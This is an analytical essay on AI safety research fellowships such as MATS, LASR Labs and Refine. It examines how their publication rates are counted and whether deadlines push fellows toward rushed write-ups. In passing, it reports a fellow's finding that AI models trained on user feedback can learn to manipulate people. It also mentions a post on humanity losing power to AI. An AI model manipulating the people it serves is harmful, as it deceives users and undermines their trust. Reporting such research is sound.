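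Anthropic's hiring figures have the same problem. In the earlier posting, it said that over 40% of fellows had received a full-time offer, and it now says that over 35% have joined the company. Fellows can turn down offers, so the two figures could come from equally successful cohorts.

### The MATS extension in spring 2024

MATS reported a 75% publication rate for its April to July 2024 extension, a figure that includes posts and code. If that rate applies to all 36 fellows, 27 of them published.

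The share of fellows with a peer-reviewed paper is less certain, because MATS describes it in two ways. It says in the summary of its review that 57% of those who published had work accepted to a conference, but in the body that around 57% of the total cohort published a peer-reviewed paper.

| Reading | Calculation | Share of all fellows | Fellows out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary: 57% of those who published | 0.57 × 0.75 | 43% | About 15 |
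| Body: 57% of everyone | None needed | 57% | 20 or 21 |

The "around 57%" could be a share of the respondents who had published or of all respondents, and the arithmetic fits both. MATS had 18 responses to its follow-up survey and interviews. If 14 of those people had published, 8 with accepted papers would be 57% of the 14, while 10 with accepted papers would be 56% of the 18. It is safer to say that between 40% and 60% of respondents had a peer-reviewed paper.

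The small number of responses is a bigger problem than the wording. Another survey, at the end of the extension, got 16 replies, mostly from fellows at the London office, although nearly half the group worked remotely. MATS doesn't specify which survey the publication figures came from or whether staff also looked up fellows' publications. If the figures came only from the follow-up, and 14 of its 18 respondents had published, the true rate for the extension could be from 39% (if none of the other 18 fellows had published) to 89% (if all of them had). Neither extreme is likely, but fellows who had published may have been more willing to answer.

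The follow-up was also fairly early. Its data end at the beginning of December 2024, after NeurIPS had made its decisions but before ICLR had, so some fellows without a peer-reviewed paper at that point may have had one a few weeks later.

### What MATS's records show

The most detailed counts for later cohorts are in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, which links fellows' applications to a record of their publications. It is one of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026. These need some care, because they are on a separate site from MATS's own and MATS may not have checked or approved them. The text also appears to be machine-written. The front page, MATS (2026), uses "I" but names no author, and one note on a data problem ends with "Saved to project memory", which sounds like an AI coding tool.

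The publication analysis also contains at least one error, because two of its tables disagree by one person on how many fellows from Winter 2026 had published. An error of that size would barely affect the totals below, but there could be others that an outsider can't detect. The totals are still worth using because there are no official figures to replace them. MATS's home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, reports 631 participants and more than 220 papers since late 2021, but not how many participants have published.

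The analysis labels cohorts with numbers such as 5.0 and 5.1. In its review of the spring 2024 extension, MATS calls that extension "MATS 5.1" and the previous one 4.1. So ".1" marks fellows who went on to the extension, and ".0" marks those who did only the main program. The table lists the season for each label and the time between the end of the main program and the date of the analysis.

| Main program | Approximate wait | Main program only | Also did the extension | All fellows |
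|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 25 months | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 65% |
| Summer 2024 | 20 months | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 76% |
| Winter 2025 | 13 months | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 77% |
| Summer 2025 | 9 months | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 59% |
| Total | | 69 of 116 (59%) | 134 of 179 (75%) | 69% |

The analysis doesn't define "publication". The underlying record has paper and citation counts for each fellow, so forum posts probably don't count but preprints probably do. It also isn't clear whether a paper has to come from the fellow's MATS project. A fellow who went back to a PhD and published on something else might still be in the table.

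Fellows who attended more than once appear only under their latest cohort, which affects the first row most. MATS had 63 fellows in Winter 2023–24, 36 of whom did the extension, but the table has only 51, 25 of whom did the extension. Some of the missing fellows presumably came back for a later program. The full cohort's rate would be 52% if none of the 12 missing fellows had published and 71% if all of them had. Later rows are more complete, with 73 of approximately 80 fellows from Winter 2025 and 96 of 98 from Summer 2025.

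The 76% for the 2024 extension is almost the same as the 75% from MATS's own review, but this isn't independent confirmation. The review counted posts and code after about four months, while the later figure probably counts papers after nearly two years.

### Surveys give a different answer

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS also asked alumni about their publications. The survey analysis gives percentages by cohort, which together imply that 68 of 106 respondents (64%) had published since MATS. That is close to the 68% in the 2024 alumni survey, which counted forum posts.

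A survey can overstate how many fellows publish. All 10 respondents from the Winter 2023–24 program and its extension reported a publication, but records show one for only 33 of 51 fellows. A broader definition of publication in the survey could explain some of that gap, but a more likely reason is that alumni whose careers had gone well were more inclined to reply. MATS warns that the survey heavily overrepresents successful and engaged alumni. The analysis also counts a missing answer as a "no", which makes the survey figures too low, though this error is smaller.

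Unlike the records, the survey separates papers at top conferences from publications of any kind. Of the 106 respondents, 64% had published something, and 35 (33%) reported a paper at a top conference. A program could truthfully advertise either percentage.

### Does the extension make fellows more likely to publish?

In each of the four cohorts, fellows who did the extension published more often than those who didn't, by 10 to 32 percentage points. With all four cohorts combined, the gap is only 15 points, because 42% of the extension fellows came from Summer 2025, the cohort with the least time to publish, compared with 18% of the other fellows. The average gap within cohorts is about 20 points.

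Fellows who get the extension and those who don't would probably have published at different rates without it. MATS chooses who gets it, partly on the quality of their research so far, and fellows with nothing worth finishing may not apply. The gap of 15 or 20 points therefore doesn't show how much the extension raises a fellow's chance of publishing.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose that the extension doesn't help at all. Among 100 fellows, 60 have a promising project, and 80% of them will publish with or without the extension. The other 40 have a weaker project, and 40% of them will publish. MATS accepts 50 fellows with promising projects and 10 with weaker ones into the extension.

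- **Extension:** 40 of the 50 and 4 of the 10 publish, so the rate is 44 out of 60, or 73%.
- **No extension:** 8 of the remaining 10 and 12 of the remaining 30 publish, so the rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%.

The difference is 23 points even though the hypothetical extension had no effect, and it is larger than the difference in MATS's records. The real extension almost certainly has some effect, but we can't tell from the records how much. Fellows say they used the time to finish experiments and write papers, and several more months of paid research ought to help.

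The fellows who skip the extension are also an odd comparison group. Some have taken jobs where they can't publish, which may be a better result for them than a paper. The group has also shrunk, as the share of fellows doing an extension rose from about half in the table's Winter 2023–24 row to 78% in Summer 2025, when only 21 people skipped it. One more publication among those 21 would raise their rate by nearly five percentage points.

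A better test would compare applicants who narrowly got the extension with those who narrowly missed it, because their projects should be similar in quality. MATS has the scores to do this, but it accepts over 80% of extension applicants. A cohort of 120 might therefore have only about 20 rejections, few of them near the cutoff, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts to learn much.

### The Winter 2026 cohort after six weeks

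Of the 87 Winter 2026 fellows, 12 (14%) had a publication on record by 10 May 2026. The other table lists 13 (15%). The previous cohort's rate was 59%, but the difference in percentages alone doesn't show that something went badly wrong.

The fellows had not had time, because their symposium was on 28 March, six weeks before the count on 10 May. A fellow who finished in March could have posted a preprint by then but couldn't have had the finished work accepted at NeurIPS, which makes its decisions in September. According to the analysis, these fellows had about six months to publish, but they had closer to four, even counting from the start of the program in January.

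If Winter 2026 fellows eventually publish at the same rate as Summer 2024 fellows, about 66 of the 87 will publish something, and the May count will have included fewer than one in five of them.

Even the 12 may not all have published work from the program. The cohort averaged 2.2 citations per fellow, or around 190 in total. Twelve people would be very unlikely to collect that many from new papers in a few months, so the record probably includes at least one paper that a fellow had started before MATS.

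The Winter 2026 row also can't be compared with the "main program only" column. Most of these fellows were probably about to begin an extension, but the analysis counts them under the main program because it doesn't include their extension cohort yet. The 48% for Summer 2025 covers only fellows who left after the main program.

Including such a recent cohort lowers the overall publication rate considerably. From Winter 2023–24 to Summer 2025, 203 of 295 fellows (69%) had a publication. Adding Winter 2026 makes it 215 of 382 (56%), a drop of 13 points, even though the earlier fellows published no less. Anthropic's figure could have fallen for the same reason.

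### Programs that count projects instead of people

LASR Labs gives its rates per paper. It says on its website that four of its five groups in 2023 had a paper accepted at a NeurIPS workshop or at ICLR, and that NeurIPS workshops accepted all five papers from Summer 2024. It says in its call for Summer 2026 that NeurIPS accepted half of the spring 2025 cohort's papers.

If every member of those five teams was an author, 100% of LASR's Summer 2024 fellows had a paper that passed some outside review, a higher share than any at MATS or Anthropic. But LASR requires each team to write a paper, and a team of four needs only one for all four people to count. MATS fellows mostly have individual projects and no such requirement. LASR's format seems very good at getting each fellow's name on a paper, but the figures don't show that a LASR fellow does more research.

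The numbers are also small. LASR Labs lists three main conference papers at NeurIPS 2025, one of which appears to be the absorption paper from Summer 2024. If the other two account for the "50%", the spring 2025 cohort had four papers, and one more rejection would have cut the rate to 25%. If LASR counted workshop papers in the 50%, the cohort may have had more papers, and the figure may be less impressive.

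SPAR says that most projects lead to published papers or preprints, without giving a number, but this is hard to reconcile with the totals from Kairos, which runs SPAR. During the Fall 2025 round, Kairos reported more than 800 people supported and more than 50 publications. At about four mentees per project, that is around 200 projects and one publication for every four. Leaving out the 309 mentees in the Fall 2025 round, whose papers could hardly have appeared yet, raises the share to about 40%. Kairos may be missing many preprints, particularly those finished long after the program, but these figures suggest that fewer than half of projects lead to a paper or preprint.

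AI Safety Camp lists what each team produced but doesn't calculate a publication rate. In a comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, the critic who had found only two recent papers in the camp's funding appeal compared them with the 52 participants in the latest camp and called the result "a pretty poor rate". The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the papers could have come from two editions of the camp and a paper can have several authors. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimates that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers, whether or not their camp project led to a paper, so that figure isn't a publication rate either.

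Programs also admit different people. The unsigned MATS analysis tested whether applications could predict who would later publish. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, its statistical models identified the one who published roughly 72–78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models would do worse on new applicants, because the analysis built and tested them on the same fellows. For the two latest cohorts, the best predictor was a score for the applicant's previous publications. A program can therefore raise its publication rate, without teaching fellows anything, by admitting people who already know how to publish.

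### What would a comparable figure need?

A comparable rate would be calculated over everyone who entered the program, including people who dropped out, took a job or ignored the survey. Programs can look up papers without asking fellows, as MATS apparently already does. They would need to contact fellows only about work that is hard to find, such as a tool or a confidential policy memo.

Every fellow should also have the same amount of time to publish, counted from when they enter the program. Counting from the end would give a MATS fellow with a year-long extension far longer than a LASR fellow. Eighteen months would be reasonable, because it allows for slow conference decisions and gives most fellows a chance to resubmit after a rejection. The Summer 2025 MATS cohort reaches that point in December 2026, so MATS could calculate the rate for all 98 fellows now.

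Programs should report separately how many fellows produced forum posts, preprints, workshop papers, main conference papers and software, counting each fellow once in every category that applies. They should also report how many fellows produced anything at all. Programs should state whether the work came from the fellowship project, since a fellow's unrelated PhD paper is weak evidence about the program.

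Finally, the figure should distinguish first authors, joint first authors and everyone else. Anthropic's original goal specified first or joint first authorship, but "over 80% of fellows produced papers" doesn't show how many fellows met it. LASR would need the distinction too, because otherwise the rate would be the same whether four fellows were joint first authors on one paper or each led their own.

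## Do these expectations push fellows toward quick public write-ups?

They sometimes do, most clearly when programs set publication deadlines. LASR Labs does this with papers, and a 2022 program called Refine did it with forum posts. MATS has also seen conference deadlines change what its fellows work on. There is much less evidence that fellows publish early because they need something for their CVs, or because their programs need results to show funders.

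Publication dates can show how quickly fellows publish, but not whether they rushed by posting half-checked results because the program was ending. A small result posted after five weeks may still be finished work. To find out whether fellows rushed, someone would have to ask them what they would have done with more time, or compare similar fellows under different rules. No program appears to have published such a controlled comparison.

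| Possible pressure | What it should lead to | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed end date and a public event | Write-ups appear around the event | Clear where the program requires a write-up, slight elsewhere |
| Conference deadlines | Fellows plan their work around submission dates | MATS saw this in 2024 |
| Fellows' need for a publication | Fellows publish before applying for jobs, grants or an extension | Many fellows worry about their publication record, but it isn't known whether they publish sooner because of it |
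| Programs' need for countable results | Programs steer fellows toward outputs they can count | Programs display counts, but there is no public sign that funders ask for them |

### Do write-ups appear at the end of a program?

LASR Labs can push fellows to publish quickly because it requires a paper by the last day of the program. The team that studied feature absorption posted its preprint two days after the program ended in September 2024.

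MATS fellows have less reason to hurry, because they can finish the program with a poster or a talk. In Summer 2023, every fellow gave a ten-minute talk at a closing symposium, and many also gave informal five-minute talks at weekly sessions (Rocket, Gil et al., 2023). A symposium may reduce the pressure to publish, since it lets fellows present unfinished work without writing it up.

One early MATS cohort seems to have had a deadline for posts. LessWrong's *MATS Program* lists forum posts connected with the program, including 16 from July 2022. Nine of those, by eight different people, are from 17 to 19 July. One title ends with "(for SERI MATS)", the program's name at the time. Eight people are unlikely to have finished unrelated projects within three days of each other, so they were probably completing an assignment. Two of the nine posts are labeled distillations, which are explanations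 of someone else's ideas. A newcomer can write one in a few weeks, while original research usually takes longer.

For later cohorts, the same list gives a rough idea of whether fellows publish as they leave. The table counts research posts in the two weeks up to the end of the main program and in the week after it, with dates in California time.

| Cohort | End of program | Second-to-last week | Last week | Week after |
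|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 1 September | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Summer 2024 | 23 August | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Summer 2025 | 22 August | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Winter 2026 | 28 March | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | 8 | 10 | 1 |

Posting hardly increases in the last week, although all three Summer 2024 posts went up on the final day, within about six hours of each other. It drops more noticeably afterwards. Some fellows may try to get a post out before they leave, but people also travel and rest when a program ends. In 2023, the extension phase didn't start until 17 days after the main program finished.

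These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. The list is also incomplete and includes some posts by mentors and alumni. But each cohort had between 60 and 98 fellows, so even if the list misses half the posts, the great majority of fellows didn't publish on LessWrong in their last week.

### Posts from unfinished projects

Some fellows publish in the middle of a project. One group posted "[Interim research report] Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models" on 18 July 2024, the day before the Summer 2024 cohort's research plans were due. MATS had told fellows they were welcome to publish their plans on LessWrong after submitting them. The timing may be a coincidence, since MATS didn't require anyone to publish a plan or an interim report.

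On 29 July 2025, a user called GideonF posted an argument that humanity could permanently lose power even if people can shut AI systems down. The post, labelled in its title as a "MATS project summary for feedback", appeared 24 days before that summer's symposium, which left some time to use the comments.

A third post, published by the user Yegreg on 16 February 2023, is titled "Non-Unitary Quantum Logic—SERI MATS Research Sprint". A research sprint is a short, intensive project that some MATS mentors have used to decide which applicants to keep. Of the three titles, only Yegreg's connects the post to a task the program had set. The others show that fellows publish unfinished work, but not that MATS made them do it.

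### Conference deadlines

The evidence is better for conference deadlines, because MATS interviewed fellows from its spring 2024 extension about the period when those deadlines fell. It concluded that submission dates "tend to be important milestones for scholars and shape their approach and focus". NeurIPS submissions closed on 22 May and those for an ICML workshop closed a week later, so a fellow whose paper wasn't ready for NeurIPS could work on it for another week and submit it to the workshop, which had a lower standard.

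MATS considered this influence helpful. It found that fellows tended to concentrate on hands-on work and neglect project management, and thought many would make steadier progress if they planned around conference dates. Its research managers were already meeting fellows weekly and helping with papers for submission, so staff were already encouraging fellows to work to these dates. MATS wanted to do more of this, and its ideas for future extensions included "soft project milestones" that match conference deadlines.

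It is less clear whether the deadlines led to worse research. MATS doesn't report that anyone dropped an important experiment or chose an easier question to be ready by 22 May. Both are plausible, since a fellow with seven weeks left has a reason to avoid an experiment that needs ten. A deadline can also help, by making a fellow stop collecting results and check whether they support a conclusion.

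Deadlines can also delay a paper. Suppose two fellows get the same result, one on 1 April and the other on 1 June, and both want to submit it to a main machine learning conference. The April fellow has about seven weeks to write it up for NeurIPS. The June fellow has just missed the NeurIPS deadline and may wait almost four months for ICLR. The June fellow could post a preprint in the meantime, but has no reason to hurry because of the conference timetable.

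The conference deadlines also fit poorly with the main MATS program. The Summer 2026 program ran from June to August, between the NeurIPS and ICLR deadlines. Fellows in a twelve-week program that starts in January have only just begun when ICML submissions close, and have finished by the NeurIPS deadline. The main conference deadlines therefore mostly affect fellows in the extension phase, who have already been working for three months or more.

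Workshop deadlines are more likely to rush summer fellows, because NeurIPS workshops usually accept papers until late August or September. MATS lists workshop acceptances and a best paper award among the notable outputs of its Summer 2024 cohort. One of the projects it mentions found that AI models trained on user feedback can learn to manipulate people. The researchers posted about it on LessWrong on 7 November, 11 weeks after the main program ended, so they don't seem to have rushed to post there.

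### Do fellows publish because they need a publication?

Many fellows think they need to publish. Rocket and colleagues report that, at the end of the Summer 2023 program, 75% said their publication record was still an obstacle to a successful career in alignment. At the end of Winter 2023–24, the figure was over 60%.

The difference between the two cohorts probably doesn't mean much. The fellows were different people, and the research phase lasted eight weeks in Summer 2023, compared with ten in the winter. MATS also asked both groups before most fellows could have published anything from the program. A fellow with a promising half-finished paper could reasonably call their publication record an obstacle in September and be happy with it a year later.

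Fellows in the spring 2024 extension had similar worries. In a survey with 16 responses, at least 60% were concerned about whether they had enough experience for technical jobs, and MATS lists the need for research experience to be credible as a common theme. They also worried about job advertisements asking for three to five years of engineering experience, and a quick forum post wouldn't help them meet that requirement.

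A publication sometimes leads to a job. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, one person said that the skills they built and the workshop paper they produced "led directly" to a job in alignment. When alumni described how MATS had helped them in hiring rounds, 38% said it gave them legible career capital, meaning achievements that an employer can easily recognise, while 49% mentioned better research or technical skills.

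About a quarter of the alumni in that survey said that MATS had brought their publication forward by at least a month. This is the only published figure on speed, but it doesn't isolate the effect of these expectations. Alumni were comparing MATS with what they think would have happened without it, when many would have had no mentor, no office and less time for research. A fellow who works full-time with an expert can publish earlier without rushing.

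There is also some evidence against this. Most of the fellows who stayed for the spring 2024 extension felt their results were still far from publishable after ten weeks. If the need for a publication were overwhelming, more of them might have settled for a weak paper in March. One alumnus also praised MATS for "allaying insecurity and maladaptive urgency", which they thought was common among people entering the field.

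The extension doesn't require a publication. In Summer 2023, MATS accepted 25 of the 33 fellows who applied, using the same criteria as in spring 2024 (a mentor's endorsement, a research plan and outside funding). A grantmaker from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) also held a workshop to answer fellows' questions about the fund's decisions. This gave fellows good reason to impress a mentor and write a persuasive plan, but no particular reason to post results before September.

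The pressure to have written something may be stronger before a fellowship than during it. According to MATS's *Winter 2024* page, some applicants must submit writing samples, depending on the mentor or track. For its theory track, MATS wants evidence that applicants can do hard formal work, ideally in "written output we can read". An applicant without an academic paper might therefore write a few forum posts to get in. MATS also expects fellows in this track to produce "concrete artifacts" by the end of the program, but these can be technical reports, conceptual write-ups or formal results as well as papers.

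### Do programs need results to show funders?

Programs like results they can count. For example, the MATS web page for *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* puts the paper's citation count, 53, above the abstract. The paper, by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, used models trained on board games to compare ways of interpreting AI systems, and three of its nine authors were MATS fellows. After the spring 2024 extension, MATS also resolved to keep encouraging fellows to aim for publications and to keep "emphasizing legible outputs".

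No public application form, grant condition or evaluation seems to show a funder asking a fellowship program for a certain number of papers. MATS's stated reasons for encouraging publication are about fellows' progress and careers. The programs also use their publication totals to attract applicants and mentors, so they might display the same numbers even if no funder asked for them.

The closest example of a funder asking about outputs involves individual fellows. Graders of the MATS research plan, which was modelled on an LTFF application, rewarded specific planned outputs, but these didn't have to be papers. The LTFF would also decide on a grant before the fellow had produced most of the planned outputs, so its decision would come before publication.

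When AI Safety Camp appealed for funding, a critic objected that it had so few recent papers, which suggests that potential donors pay attention to papers. An organiser might well want more of them the next year after that. But this is one public dispute, and the camp still lets its teams choose campaigns, courses and software instead.

Even if funders do want countable results, that may change what fellows produce without making them publish faster. Citations build up over years, and a main conference can take four months to decide on a paper. A program that wanted to impress a funder with its h-index would do better to give fellows time to write good papers than to rush them into posting.

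### Refine's blog post days

Refine made posting part of its timetable. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, ran the program in the second half of 2022 for five people who wanted to do conceptual alignment research, which relies on theory and argument more than experiments. Adam Shimi, who organised it, hoped they would develop radically different research agendas of their own. Unlike MATS, Refine didn't match each participant with a mentor.

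Refine held its first blog post day after one week of readings, discussions and exercises, as Shimi explains in *Refine's First Blog Post Day* (2022). It held another a week later and a third in mid-September. For the third, Shimi announced on Monday that posts were due on Friday. Four participants published something, and the fifth, who was trying out a research support role, did not.

In *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* (2022), Shimi says that the main purpose of having participants publish was "pushing them to reach for some feedback". At that stage Refine wanted them to generate and revise ideas, and it planned to spend more time on legibility in October. It was therefore asking participants to publish before it had taught them to make their work easy for outsiders to follow.

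The schedule got people to post. LessWrong's *Refine* lists 19 posts by individual authors other than Shimi, and nine appeared on or just after one of the three blog post days. The participants published about 25 posts altogether, an average of five each in roughly three months.

The posts were less successful at attracting public feedback. The four from the first round received 26 comments in total, the two from the second received 6, and the three from the third received 4. Three of the nine had no comments, including one that takes 16 minutes to read. Participants also got feedback from each other and from Shimi, but little from strangers on the forum.

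One participant, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, found it hard to write full posts and instead published a set of shortforms (brief, informal notes on LessWrong) on the third day. Gietelink Oldenziel's later post, *Refine: what helped me write more?* (2022), lists shorter pieces, lower expectations, writing quickly and writing with other people among the things that helped. Gietelink Oldenziel produced six shortforms that month, on subjects from betting strategies to why people need mental breaks. Letting drafts sit for a while also helped, but that is difficult with a deadline four days away.

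In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi scored Refine 0 out of 5 against its original target, because none of the five participants had developed a radically different agenda. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't very different from established approaches. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected way to help build the field, and one felt they needed to learn more first.

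Shimi was happier with other results. All the participants became more productive, some at writing and others at improving their ideas, and all said they would highly recommend the program. He found some of the posts exciting. But Conjecture had no plans for another cohort, partly because MATS was already training conceptual researchers well and partly because Shimi thought his own research was more neglected.

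He didn't blame the blog post days for the failure. He thought he had advertised to people who were too similar, hadn't selected strongly enough for traits such as generating original ideas, and hadn't done enough early on to help participants understand the alignment problem in detail. Refine had only five participants and no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether they would have had better ideas if they had posted less. It does show that setting a date can get most newcomers to publish within weeks, but that this isn't enough to produce original research.

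Inkhaven, a bootcamp for bloggers, takes this much further by requiring participants to publish a post every day or leave, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Half A Month Of Consolation Writing Advice*. That rule seems reasonable for aspiring bloggers, but a fellow running a two-week experiment would have to write about something else to follow it.

### Should fellows post early?

Shimi argues for posting early because other people can help while the work is still easy to change. If a commenter finds a flaw in the third week, the fellow can still switch direction, but a conference reviewer may not find it until after the fellowship has ended. Shimi also said, in reply to a comment on Conjecture's retrospective, that he had tried to pass on to MATS the importance of "productive mistakes" in science. Fellows who wait until everything is right won't share many of these mistakes.

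A public post only brings feedback if somebody reads it. The nine MATS posts from July 2022 did about as well as the nine from Refine, and three posts in each group received no comments. A fellow who wants feedback should probably ask a few specific people as well as posting.

Early or informal posts can also preserve work that would otherwise disappear. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, a collection of findings about sparse autoencoders, the interpretability tools that the absorption team had studied. They didn't think the findings were suitable for a paper but thought other researchers might benefit from seeing them. Failed methods are a good subject for this kind of post, because several groups can otherwise waste months on the same one. But a newcomer with the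 same results would have to show much more of the evidence than experienced researchers, who can expect readers to take an informal post seriously.

Quick public write-ups also give fellows useful practice, as Gietelink Oldenziel found. Many fellows have never written up research for strangers, and someone who publishes three short pieces first will probably write a better paper than someone who starts with the paper.

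Shimi's retrospective also contains an argument for waiting. He came to think that participants should start by learning the state of the art and finding as many holes as possible in existing models of alignment. His feedback would then have been far more useful, because he would have spent less of it translating ideas into a form relevant to the problem. He wasn't writing about blog posts in particular, but the point applies to them. If a newcomer posts after a week of reading, commenters may spend their time explaining the basics.

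A more serious worry is that fellows will choose safer, smaller questions. One MATS mentor has pointed out that legible projects help fellows' careers most, even when their mentors want them to spend the time thinking carefully. The mentor thought a large majority of the projects at a recent MATS poster session had favoured fairly shallow investigations, but accepted that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months. For the next cohort, the mentor chose people who would be happy to think for the whole program without feeling they had to produce something.

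The mentor's explanation is plausible, but fellows may also work on small questions because their mentors suggested them. In Summer 2023, only about a quarter of MATS fellows had complete control over their research direction, while another quarter picked from a list or were assigned a project. Small questions also suit beginners. A fellow who spends three months on a deep question and gets nowhere will learn something, but a fellow who properly answers a modest question also learns something.

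Early posts also get little checking, because their writers have had less time and readers may not comment. Later scrutiny can make up for some of this. Other researchers found faults in the altered models that a LASR Labs team had released, for example, though the team might have found them itself with more time.

Early posting is easiest to justify when the author labels the work as unfinished and says which parts nobody has checked. The 2024 interim report and GideonF's request for feedback both have titles that show the work is unfinished. A preliminary result that looks finished is more dangerous, because other people may build on it.

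Some alumni want more than a quick post can offer. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey had about ten project ideas and planned to start with the quick ones, especially those connected to other people's work. This person didn't want to publish a write-up, get some upvotes and see it forgotten.

### Have papers replaced forum posts?

Papers have become more important, but fellows still write plenty of posts. LessWrong posts were the most common type of publication in the 2024 alumni survey. However, the totals MATS now advertises appear to consist mostly of papers, and a forum post alone wouldn't meet LASR Labs' requirement.

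The LessWrong list of MATS posts suggests a modest change in the same direction. The table counts posts that link directly to arXiv or are labeled "paper" in their titles.

| Year | Posts presenting a paper |
|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 0 |
| 2023 | 3 |
| 2024 | 5 |
| 2025 | 3 |
| 2026, to July | 4 |

These counts miss papers that an author links to only in the text of a post, and MATS grew a lot over the period, so the counts can't show what share of fellows now write papers. The change seems to have come in 2023 and 2024, with no clear trend since.

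Preliminary posts still appear. The 2026 entries include "Initial attempts to uncover patterns across many chains of thought" in January, "Preliminary Explorations on Latent Side Task Uplift" in April and a "Research update" on debate between AI models in July. Anthropic has also loosened its original target of a first-authored paper.

A greater emphasis on papers could lead fellows to publish later or sooner. A paper takes longer to write than a forum post, which should delay publication. But a team with a deadline can post a preprint that is no better checked than a forum post and looks more authoritative. If the team breaks up when the program ends, the preprint may never be revised.

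## Can a research plan or a mentor's evaluation stand in for a publication?

A mentor's evaluation can help a fellow get hired more than a publication can, if the employer trusts the mentor. A research plan is a weaker substitute, because plans' scores at MATS correlate only weakly with mentors' ratings of the same fellows.

### What employers want to know

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they need and how they choose them. Teichman presents the results as impressions, not statistics, so it isn't clear how many interviewees held each view. Few of the interviews covered governance, so the findings are weaker there. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring.

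Interviewees valued direct collaboration with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted, above credentials, interviews and publications. Their reasoning is plausible. Most technical organisations are short of senior researchers, and each can supervise only a few junior people well, so these organisations look for people who need little supervision. Someone who has worked with a candidate knows how much help that person needed, which a paper doesn't show.

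Publications can still matter earlier on, because a good paper or post may persuade a busy researcher to work with someone. Some MATS mentors and tracks also ask applicants for writing samples. Neither a paper nor a reference helps much with other jobs, such as building safety measures into a frontier AI company's products. These companies mostly use their own engineers for that work because it requires experience with their systems.

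Interviewees also said that three-month projects were often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. This is a problem for mentors' evaluations as well as papers, because a mentor who met a fellow every week for twelve weeks may not know how that fellow would have done alone.

### Two proposals

The first proposal is that every fellow should leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor. It would cover qualities such as research taste (the ability to pick promising questions and set sensible priorities), speed, communication and independence. Employers learn little from ordinary academic references because, in the study's words, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Employers give much more weight to an evaluation from an AI safety researcher whose standards they know.

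Some organisations made the second proposal, a four-week work trial to assess people for jobs. They thought trials could screen four to five times as many candidates as a normal fellowship but would produce less research. Only three four-week trials fit into twelve weeks, so they presumably assumed that each candidate would also need less support.

Someone who complains that three months is too short can still reasonably ask for shorter trials, because a trial would only test whether a person can work effectively in a particular organisation. But a candidate who doesn't get the job would probably have nothing to show for the month, while an unsuccessful job applicant from MATS at least has a poster. Neel Nanda's exploration phase is similar in length, but some of the people he turned down still wrote papers with his help.

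A standard evaluation could be especially useful in governance. Interviewees thought working inside a congressional office, think tank or government agency was far more valuable than doing a policy project in isolation. But a fellow in such a placement might spend three months on confidential memos and have no public output.

### Do good plans come from good researchers?

MATS already grades each fellow's research plan, and those grades could in principle show employers what a fellow can do. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (SRP and FRP are abbreviations for the plan), one of the unsigned May 2026 analyses of MATS's records, compares the grades with mentors' ratings and later publications. It uses rank correlations, which measure how similarly two scores order the same people. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means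 one is the reverse of the other.

| Cohort | Fellows compared | Plan score and mentor's rating | Plan score and having any publication | Plan score and number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025 | 72–76 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Summer 2025 | 98–100 | 0.11 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Winter 2026 | 86–87 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

These relationships are weak. If you picked two Winter 2025 fellows at random, the one with the higher-scoring plan would also have the higher mentor rating about 58% of the time, assuming both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped. For Winter 2026 the figure would be 52%, barely better than chance. An employer who saw only the plan scores would learn very little about what the mentors thought.

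The analysis describes the link with mentors' ratings as decreasing, but the samples are too small to confirm this. With 72 fellows, a correlation of 0.23 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.44. The range for Winter 2026 is roughly −0.15 to 0.27, so the two overlap a lot. The analysis also calls the correlations with publications "modest but generally positive", which is too generous because two of the six are negative and all six could easily be due to chance.

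MATS also changed what graders were scoring. The average plan scored 78.3 points in Winter 2025 and 79.8 in Summer 2025, then 2.8 on a new scale in Winter 2026, according to MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* A new scale doesn't affect the rank correlation within a cohort, but new criteria can. The Winter 2026 rubric was the most ambitious of the three, and its scores correlated least with the mentors' ratings.

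Team plans may weaken the link further. MATS has let teams submit a single plan, and if all the members get the same score, that score can't reflect differences between them that a mentor would notice.

Plan scores didn't predict publication for the Winter 2026 fellows, who had little time to publish, or for the Winter 2025 fellows, who had about 13 months. More time may change the result for the later cohorts, though there is no sign yet that it will.

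MATS's *Part D — Convergent & exploratory analyses* suggests that the newest research plan rubric may assess the program's impact instead of the quality of the researcher. The 2024 rubric was similar, with most of its points for justifying the project. A fellow could choose an important problem, explain it well and then run the experiments badly. A funder deciding whether a project is worth paying for might reasonably care about the plan score, but an employer looking for a good experimenter should mostly ignore it. The analysis recommends keeping the plan because it makes fellows think their project through, but not substituting it for the mentor's opinion.

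### What mentors' ratings measure

MATS asks mentors to score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. Mentors who give a fellow a high score for one of these usually give high scores for the others, which makes it harder for an employer to use the scores to find someone who is excellent at experiments but still learning about safety.

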